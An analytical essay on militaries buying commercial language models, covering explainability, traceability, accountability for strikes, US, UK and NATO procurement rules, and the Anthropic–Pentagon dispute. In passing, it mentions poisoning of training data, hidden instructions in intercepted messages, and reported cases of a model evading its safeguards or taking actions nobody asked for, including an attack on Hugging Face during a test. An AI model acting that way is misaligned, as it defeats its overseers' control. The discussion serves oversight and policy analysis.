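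Current language models cannot fully meet the demand for transparency, because nobody can reliably trace how their inputs lead to their outputs. A summary that linked each statement to its source would meet part of the demand. The officer could have followed the link for the rockets and seen the other address, although this would not have explained why the model ranked the building third.

Wood (2024) argues in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that explanations are much more useful to engineers than to soldiers. Many existing autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar signals, contain no AI. Soldiers need to know when these weapons work and when they fail, and can learn this in training without knowing how to design one. Wood argues that the same is true of opaque AI. In combat, a short explanation may omit the factor that mattered, and nobody has time to read a long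 one. Explanations can also mislead. In one case, the heat map explaining why an image classifier might label a picture of a dog "husky" was almost identical to the heat map for the label "flute".

Wood compares an opaque system to a combat dog. A good handler cannot read the dog's mind but knows from long experience when it will obey and when it might not. Wood would therefore assign trained handlers to particular systems, and fears that commanders may instead treat explainability as a formality. In 1988, the crew of the US warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's combat system, a poor interface and bad communication between units, none of which an explanation of the software would have fixed.

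The comparison with a dog works less well for a commercial language model. A handler may work with the same dog for years, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight and keep its name. Wood also assumes that the armed forces test a system extensively and that it doesn't learn while in use. An army could come close to these conditions by staying on one version and retraining its staff before each change, but it would have to give up automatic updates.

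Testing has limits too. Buchan worries that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes fighters from civilians so well in tests, its success may be "more luck than judgement". A long run of successes is still evidence, but only about conditions like those in the tests. The ICRC points out that armies at war deliberately change their behaviour, so data from before a conflict can quickly become unrepresentative.

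Even a model that performs as well as it did in tests can mislead an officer. Suppose it flags 95% of military buildings and 2% of civilian ones.

| | Military buildings | Civilian buildings | Military buildings flagged | Civilian buildings flagged | Share of flagged buildings that are military |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 500 | 500 | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| City district | 20 | 980 | 19 | About 20 | About 49% |

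An officer who remembers the 98% from training will trust the model far too much in the city. About half of the buildings it flags there are civilian, because civilian buildings are much more common there than in the test set. The reviewers should therefore ask how often a flagged building is military in the kind of place where the army will fight.

Armies also need to test how well their officers check the model's output. The ICRC warns that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when other information contradicts it, is stronger under stress. The Australian Army Research Centre found little empirical evidence that labels an AI adds to objects on a screen reduce errors or improve ethical decisions on the battlefield. An army could plant false summaries in its exercises and count how many its officers catch. If they catch nine out of ten when given an hour but only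 three out of ten when given five minutes, the army should not rely on five-minute approvals.

Wood is probably right that the officer in the warehouse case needed the original reports more than an account of the model's reasoning. Such an account would be more useful to the investigators because, as Wood agrees, explanations help people work out what went wrong. But if the model is commercial, the engineers best placed to work that out are employed by the developer.

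### Are commercial models unfit for targeting?

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that officer training would not solve the more basic problem of traceability. Military and safety-critical systems normally have to be traceable, meaning that someone has tracked and documented everything that went into them. But the military customer of a commercial foundation model cannot trace the model's training data or the people who rated its outputs, so an enemy could poison the data or get some raters to give misleading scores.

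Khlaaf and colleagues are also concerned about personal data. Commercial models learn from information about civilians, which armed forces could use for surveillance or to compile target lists. Enemies could use the same models, or query them to extract personal data. The researchers conclude that military AI may need to be separate from commercial foundation models. But they acknowledge that a model built only for the military could still be inaccurate and leak its training data.

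A secure network removes some of these risks, because an outsider cannot send queries to the army's copy. It does not protect against documents that someone planted before training. Intercepted enemy messages still reach the model and could contain hidden instructions. Since the developer probably sells a similar model to the public, an enemy can practise attacks on that one first. Khlaaf and colleagues support their case with published attacks on AI models, not with tests of a system in military use, so they show that these weaknesses are plausible but not how often they would matter in practice.

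*The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military (2023)* takes the opposite side, arguing that the debate should consider human weaknesses as well as those of machines, and how AI could improve each step of military decision-making. Two tired analysts with 600 reports to read might also confuse two warehouses on the same street. The ICRC accepts that well-designed tools could reduce civilian harm, for instance by tracking where civilians are or recognising protected emblems.

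A fair test would compare officers who have the model with officers who do not, given the same reports and the same time, but it would not measure the risk that an enemy has poisoned the model. A poisoned model could fail in every unit at once, at a moment the enemy chooses, whereas tired analysts make different mistakes at different times. This risk is a strong reason not to treat the model's summary as evidence for a strike. It is a weaker reason not to use the model to find reports for an analyst to read, although the model could still miss the one that mattered.

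### Can anyone fairly take the blame?

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that fighting a war justly requires that someone can fairly be held responsible for each death. He considered whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be held responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets kills someone, and he rejected all three. The programmers could not foresee everything the weapon would do, and may have warned the buyer about this. The commander did not control the weapon's choice. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow therefore concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

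In the warehouse case, a person made the decision, so his argument does not apply directly. It becomes relevant if the approval is a formality. An officer with ten seconds to approve each target has little more control than a commander who launches an autonomous weapon.

Wood thinks it is reasonable to hold a handler responsible for a dog's mistakes, even though nobody can fully predict a dog, because the handler's job is to recognise when it may misbehave. Applied to a model, this standard is fair to an officer who has been properly trained with it and can refuse to use it, but not to one who received it last week.

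The philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that a senior person could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. There would always be someone to blame, and that person would have a strong reason to insist on thorough tests. But agreeing to take the blame does not give anyone more control over the weapon, and a junior officer asked to accept it might feel unable to refuse.

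A more convincing reply to Sparrow is that people can fairly be held responsible for decisions made long before the strike, such as buying the model, choosing whether to review it, and setting the number of targets per shift. These were ordinary decisions with foreseeable risks. If everyone acted carefully and the model failed in a way nobody could have expected, there may be no one to blame. This is already accepted under the law of war when a shell is defective or a trusted informant lies. But investigators can often examine the remains of a shell or question the informant again. With a sealed model, they may be unable to tell a real accident from a fault the developer knew about.

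### What is known about current use

Companies have announced that their commercial language models are available to armed forces. Wei and Shu recount that Anthropic and the data company Palantir began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies in late 2024. In July 2025, Anthropic announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for national security.

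The evidence on targeting comes mostly from journalists. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) summarises press reports that US forces used the Maven Smart System for strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Maven, which Palantir owns, combines data from military sensors, data brokers and the open web with AI tools that recommend targets. Toh and Mullins list language models from Anthropic and OpenAI among these tools. Their opinion article argues against the Pentagon's dependence on technology companies, but it cites reporting by the *Washington Post* and *Wired*. NATO has also bought Maven.

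These reports are reasonable evidence that US forces have carried out strikes using a platform that includes commercial language models. They do not establish that a language model proposed any particular target, or that its mistake killed any particular civilian. Showing either would require records like those described in the warehouse case, which armed forces rarely publish.

Israel's systems in Gaza, which often come up in the same debate, are not evidence about commercial language models. Investigative journalists reported that one system, Lavender, marked people as suspected militants and that another, Gospel, suggested buildings to attack, with human analysts checking the suggestions. Khlaaf and colleagues say these systems contributed to many civilian deaths, but note that neither is a foundation model. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, points out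 that Israel has revealed little about how its systems work, which makes the reports hard to confirm or refute.

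## What do armed forces require of AI vendors?

An army that buys a commercial model depends on the developer for some of the information an investigation needs, such as whether anyone already knew that the model confuses similar addresses. The EU's AI Act will give the benefits office some help, because from December 2027 the maker of its product must state the product's accuracy. The Act won't help the army in this way, because it excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The preamble's reasons are that national security is each member state's own responsibility and that international law is the better framework for regulating lethal force.

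The exclusion depends on how people use a system. If an army lends its logistics software to a civilian relief agency, the Act applies to that use. The Act also covers a general-purpose model that is sold to the public as well as to armed forces, so its developer must publish a summary of the training content, which the army can read. But if a firm builds a targeting tool on that model and sells the tool only to armed forces, the Act doesn't require it to give them accuracy figures. The army has to get those figures through its contract, and what it asks for depends largely on its government's policy.

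### What US policy requires

In February 2020, the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", calls for relevant staff to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and its development, and to be able to audit its data sources and methods. Taken literally, this would rule out most commercial language models, because their developers keep the training data secret. But the department could interpret "appropriate" to mean that its staff need to know only how a model performs.

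The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons with autonomous functions to go through realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. The armed services must test later changes as well. The technologies and data sources in these weapons must be transparent to relevant staff, who must be able to audit and explain them. If a new version of an approved autonomous weapon uses substantially different algorithms, senior officials generally have to approve it again.

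However, the directive applies only to weapon systems, so a language model that just ranks buildings for an officer probably falls outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software-driven "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition.

The policies have changed quickly in 2026, and some older ones are still in force alongside newer ones with different aims.

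| Policy | What it means for a supplied model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI ethical principles (2020) | Staff should understand how the developer made it | Still part of Directive 3000.09 |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Strict tests and explainable data sources, but only for weapons | No replacement publicly reported, though one was due by 3 September |
| National Security Memorandum 25 (2024) | President Biden's rules for AI in national security | Rescinded in June 2026 |
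| Pentagon AI strategy (January 2026) | Fast adoption, and no vendor limits on lawful use | In force |
| National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (June 2026) | No vendor may disable or change a model without approval | In force |
| Procurement memo (October 2026) | Vendors must document how a language model meets two principles on truthfulness and neutrality | In force |

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to replace the directive. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, which favors using it to tighten the directive's definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the current text has no specific testing protocols for AI.

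An update could fill these gaps or weaken the existing rules. A week after the memorandum, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defence secretary how he would reduce the risks if the update sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited the human judgement commanders can exercise. The memorandum says commanders remain accountable for how their forces use AI, but it does not require vendors to tell them how they trained their models.

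### New models within 30 days

The Department of War's January strategy (2026) directs officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning a model whose behaviour does not fully match what its users want. The department wants to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and sets up a board that can waive any requirement not in a statute.

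Whether 30 days is enough to test a new model depends on the fault. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a model wrongly merges reports about different buildings less than 1% of the time. By the rule of three, it needs about 300 test cases with no failures. If each case takes an hour to write, two analysts can write them all in a month, and the army can reuse them for the next model as long as they stay secret. The army would find it harder to test the model in realistic exercises, review the law and retrain every officer who has learned how the old model behaves. A month also gives outsiders little time to find faults that the developer had not looked for.

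The department is buying from many developers at once. In May 2026, it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use" (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Each new model needs its own tests, because a result for OpenAI's model isn't evidence about Google's.

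The department has little capacity to check this work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026 (Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). Other parts of the department also test AI, but the shortage is a poor sign for an organisation that plans to adopt new models within a month.

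Most military users will use these models for less dangerous work. GenAI.mil, a website that opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, is meant for more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reports that Grok and ChatGPT were added in August 2026 with authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. That authorisation concerns the security of the systems where the data are stored and processed, so it is not evidence that the models summarise reports accurately.

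One official complained in September that GenAI.mil had no API. The testing methods described earlier, such as changing one street name and running the reports another 100 times, are easy to automate through an API but tedious in a chat window, so a unit without an API will probably test far less.

### The October memo

On 20 October 2026, John Tenaglia, a senior Pentagon contracting official, sent the armed services a memo on buying language models. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, describes its three templates:

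- a form on which the unit that wants the product selects how much transparency to require;
- standard text for the invitation to bid, telling vendors which documents to supply;
- standard text for the contract itself.

Tenaglia described compliance with the White House's directives as mandatory, but units can adapt the wording to the purchase and its risks. The memo applies the same two principles as OMB's civilian memo, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and is meant to get enough information to judge whether a model complies with them.

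An attachment to the memo acknowledges that a contractor's position in the supply chain limits what it can disclose, with more information "generally being available from sources closer to the original LLM developer". OMB had said this in almost the same words. An army that buys directly from OpenAI can ask the people who trained the model. If it gets the model inside another company's intelligence platform, that company can describe its own instructions and filters but has to ask OpenAI about everything else. Some of the companies in the May agreements, including Oracle and Amazon Web Services, also sell access to other developers' models, so an army that contracts with a large technology firm is not always dealing directly with the model's developer.

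The remark is accurate, and the memo is right to warn buyers about it. But a contractor that has never asked the developer for an error rate could use it as an excuse, truthfully reporting that the information is unavailable. The buyer would do better to require the contractor to name the developer, show what it asked for, and pass on the reply.

Of the two principles, truth-seeking is the one that bears on reliability in war, more than its political origins suggest. A model that complies must acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The model in the warehouse case did the opposite when it combined two reports about different buildings into one confident summary. OMB notes that truth-seeking will matter more than neutrality for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents, and the same is true of one that summarises intelligence. Several of the additional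 items on OMB's list could help an army if the buyer asked for them.

| What the buyer could request | How it could help in the warehouse case |
|---|---|
| Test scores on ambiguous questions compared with straightforward ones | They could show whether the model tends to guess when reports conflict |
| The developer's instructions for incomplete or contradictory information | Testers could see what the model is supposed to do, then check whether it does it |
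| Features that make the model cite its sources | The officer could open the report about the rockets and see the other address |
| The kinds of output that filters block | Investigators would know whether a filter might have removed a relevant sentence |
| Any training or development that took place abroad, and where | It might bear on the risk of tampering, but not on the model's accuracy |

OMB also advises agencies to make these requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end the contract if a vendor breaks a requirement and refuses to correct the problem. This gives a buyer more power than a voluntary fact sheet does.

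Even so, the list was not written for war, and a vendor could provide every document on it without testing its model on contradictory reports from informants and drones, in two languages, with half the place names misspelled. OMB's requirements also do not bind national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for weapons and for command and control, though OMB encourages agencies to apply them there where practicable. Buyers may therefore have the most freedom to leave these questions out when they are buying systems whose mistakes could kill someone.

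### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In autumn 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a law that would require the largest vendors to keep reporting after the sale. According to Vincent, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act would cover companies with AI deals with the department worth $100 million or more, subject to some further conditions. The department would have 180 days to write the detailed regulations.

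| Deadline | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|
| At least every 90 days | Certify that the information it has given the department is still accurate and complete |
| Within 72 hours of discovery | Report a national security incident, such as the theft of a model's weights |
| Within seven days of finding that a problem is material | Report a serious vulnerability in the model, or worrying behaviour |

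Companies would also have to describe their security measures and disclose past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took actions nobody had asked for. A buyer with black-box access could hardly discover this information alone. One example is the attack on Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's internal tests.

The bill would require the company to report who has access to the model's weights and training, and any sabotage of the training data, but not what the model learned from. These reports are useful against poisoning, but a list of people with access does not help investigators find out whether ordinary, untampered data made a model likely to confuse two warehouses on the same street. Banks presents the bill as a defence against spies and insiders, and its reporting duties suit that purpose better than they suit an inquiry into a mistaken strike.

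The seven-day deadline also gives companies more time than it appears to, because it runs from when the company finds that a problem is material. If engineers notice in March that a model merges similar addresses, but the company doesn't decide until June that the problem is material, it could report in June and still be on time. The regulations could solve this by defining material faults in advance, for example as any repeatable error that changes the identity or location of a person or building. They should also specify how to measure the $100 million threshold. In 2025, the department signed contracts with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. All four would meet the threshold if the maximum value counts, but perhaps not if only money already spent counts.

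The law would exclude smaller vendors whatever definition it used, although a product that cost $5 million can also misidentify a building. The threshold is easier to defend for security reports than for fault reports, because a small firm that builds on someone else's model has no weights to protect but knows which errors its customers have reported.

The bill was still a proposal when Vincent described it on 8 October. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the senators will have to introduce it again.

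### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's models were the first leading commercial models on classified US military networks. The company wanted its contract to prohibit using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous lethal weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". When the two sides could not agree, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026, which shut the company out of military systems.

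Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, argued that nobody should put the military's rules "in the hands of one private company" (quoted in Toh and Mullins). This is a strong argument about who should make the law. Voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive, and an officer mid-operation cannot stop to ask whether a vendor approves. Many armed forces would also find it intolerable if a supplier could withdraw a tool during a war because it disagreed with how they were using it.

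Anthropic argued publicly that leading models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values. The reliability argument, like the rest of the problem, stems from a gap in knowledge. A developer has seen internal tests and failures that its customer has not, so its refusal to supply a model for a particular use can be a safety warning. Lawfulness is also a weaker standard than reliability, because it may be lawful to try a model on a task at which it often fails, at least until someone knows about the failures.

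On a classified network, a developer generally cannot see how its customer uses the model, so Anthropic would have had to trust the Pentagon to respect the limits. The Pentagon also could not determine by inspecting the model what Anthropic had trained it to do or refuse. A developer cannot switch off a copy running on a closed network from outside, but it still trained the weights and supplies each new version. In June, Anthropic briefly applied a hidden filter to people developing rival AI models, which confirmed that a vendor can make a model less useful to some customers without telling them, although that filter was unrelated to the armed forces.

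The courts have reached opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's designation and its other actions against Anthropic were "illegal and baseless", as Vincent reported. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Both rulings can stand because the Pentagon had used two laws and each court considered only one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (The Next Web, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), described the appeals ruling as still standing in mid-November.

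The majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, since OpenAI, Google and xAI can also influence the models they train. They differ in having agreed to the Pentagon's terms, which is evidence of what they intend, not of what they can do. If the ability to influence a model is a security risk, a government needs some way to check every vendor's updates, including those of vendors it has good relations with.

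NSPM-11 is meant to settle the matter for future contracts. Agencies must ensure, through contract clauses or otherwise, that no company can stop them using an AI system they depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House also told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. Fudan University reports that the Council on Foreign Relations traces the clause on vendor control to the Anthropic dispute.

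The requirement to approve changes would help an investigator, because the army would know which version it was running and when that had changed. But approval means little unless the approver has test results. A contract that allows any lawful use does not remove a refusal that the developer has trained into the weights. To remove it, the developer would have to supply a specially trained version, which the public system card and most outside tests would not cover.

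Civilian buyers have moved the other way on this point. In its second draft of the contract terms described earlier, GSA dropped a clause that would have required AI systems to produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that commented on both drafts.

### Moving to other models

Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others by 10 September, and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Work on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading model can change every month, or even every week.

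Toh and Mullins were less convinced in late October. They thought it unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement, and cited press reports that the Pentagon was struggling to remove Claude from important systems. Those reports date from March, so they are weak evidence about the situation in October. Michael's figure is more recent, but he is the official responsible for the move, and the figure measures how much work has moved rather than how well the new models do it.

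His evidence on quality was that people using Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's model and found Grok much faster than both. But a model that is fast and popular with users can still mistake two warehouses for one. To find out whether the change made targeting more or less accurate, the Pentagon would have to give the old and new models the same reports and count the errors, including those that only one of them makes. If it has done so, it has not published the results.

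Toh and Mullins also think that changing vendors would not end the military's deeper dependence on private companies. The military mostly rents its models, and although public money paid for Maven's development, Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the armed forces. Replacing a language model inside it does not change who controls the data systems around the model. They want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop, maintain and oversee these systems, though they accept that this would cost more at first.

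### Do replaceable models help with explanation?

Wei and Shu offer a design for keeping control while still buying commercial models. By "decision sovereignty" they mean that the state keeps authority over six things:

- which outputs may inform which actions;
- which model handles each task;
- which version runs, and when it changes;
- when the system refuses or passes a case to a more senior person;
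- the logs;
- final approval.

They describe several ways a vendor can influence military decisions without giving orders. Some are obvious, such as building its own policies into a model or threatening to withdraw it. Influence can also grow slowly through habit, as officers and buyers who have used one product for years come to expect what it does and write their next requirements to match.

In the proposed design, the commercial model is replaceable, and state-owned software sits between it and its users. The software labels each piece of incoming data with its source, chooses a model, converts the output into a standard format, applies the state's rules, sends the result to a person for approval and records every step. If a vendor withdraws, the army switches to another model or a simpler procedure. Under the proposal, buyers would test a system by asking whether the mission could continue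 if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

The Pentagon's January strategy already requires systems with replaceable components and enough documentation for another company to connect to them without the main contractor's help. Wei and Shu, though, keep the details of their own method a trade secret, so nobody else can test whether it works as described.

Replaceability clearly helps with continuity, but its value for explanation is more mixed. Suppose the army in the warehouse case has access to three vendors' models, and investigators give all three the same reports. If only the original model merges the two buildings, the fault probably lies in that model. If all three do, the investigators should look first at the reports and the army's own instructions, although the models could share a weakness. An army tied to one vendor could not make this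 comparison. The comparison helps locate the fault, but it does not explain how the model made the mistake or provide any information about the training data.

The army could also use a second model as a check before a strike. Suppose each model wrongly merges 5% of the pairs of reports it reads. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 0.25% of pairs. But developers train on much of the same public text, and some train on the outputs of other models, so two models may fail on the same confusing addresses. In the worst case, both would be wrong on the same 5% of pairs, and their agreement would make the officer more confident in a false summary. The army has to measure how often the models fail together, because it can't calculate this from their separate error rates.

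Frequently replacing models can make their outputs harder to explain. Once the army has disconnected a model, investigators can no longer rerun a disputed case on it unless the army kept a copy or the vendor agreed to preserve one. Officers who had learned when to distrust the old model have to learn this again for the new one. Converting outputs to the standard format may also discard information that only some models provide, such as their written reasoning or the probabilities they gave to different words. The army could avoid this by saving the raw output first.

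The greatest benefit of being able to switch vendors may be the leverage it gives a customer to demand error rates, notice of known faults and the right to rerun old cases. So far, the Pentagon has used its buying power mainly to get new models quickly and to remove vendors' limits on use. It could also use that power to get better documentation, because a vendor that refused would risk losing the work to one of seven others.

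### British and NATO rules

Britain's Ministry of Defence published its main rules for AI, a directive called JSP 936, in November 2024. The directive puts into practice five ethical principles from 2022. One of them, "understanding", requires that the relevant people understand an AI system and its outputs well enough for their role, and that designers build in the means for them to do so. Each defence organisation must also assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and make a named senior officer responsible for the organisation's AI.

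The British principle is easier to apply to a supplied model than the American one. An officer can understand a summary well enough to check it if every statement links to the original report, even if nobody in the ministry has seen the training data. The American text expressly mentions development processes and data sources, so on paper it requires more of a developer, but the US has also told its officials to deploy new models within 30 days. A buyer in either country can decide that very little understanding is "appropriate", and the public would rarely find out.

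NATO's members agreed on six principles in 2021, including one on explainability and traceability. Like the British and American principles, it calls for AI that is appropriately understandable, and it provides for checks by NATO or by individual countries. Wei and Shu note that NATO's 2024 revision of its AI strategy put more emphasis on testing, responsible use and systems that work together across the alliance. Neither document gives an ally the right to question a developer. JSP 936, which binds people who work in British defence, likewise applies to vendors only through their contracts.

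If a British officer approves a strike using a summary from an American company's platform that allies share, Britain has to answer for the strike, but the US may hold the contract that determines who can ask the developer about the model. Wei and Shu suggest that allies agree on common formats for logs, data sources and human approvals, and leave each country free to choose its own models. British investigators could then read the American system's records. To learn whether the developer already knew of a fault, they would still need either a right to ask under their own contract or an American official willing to ask for them.
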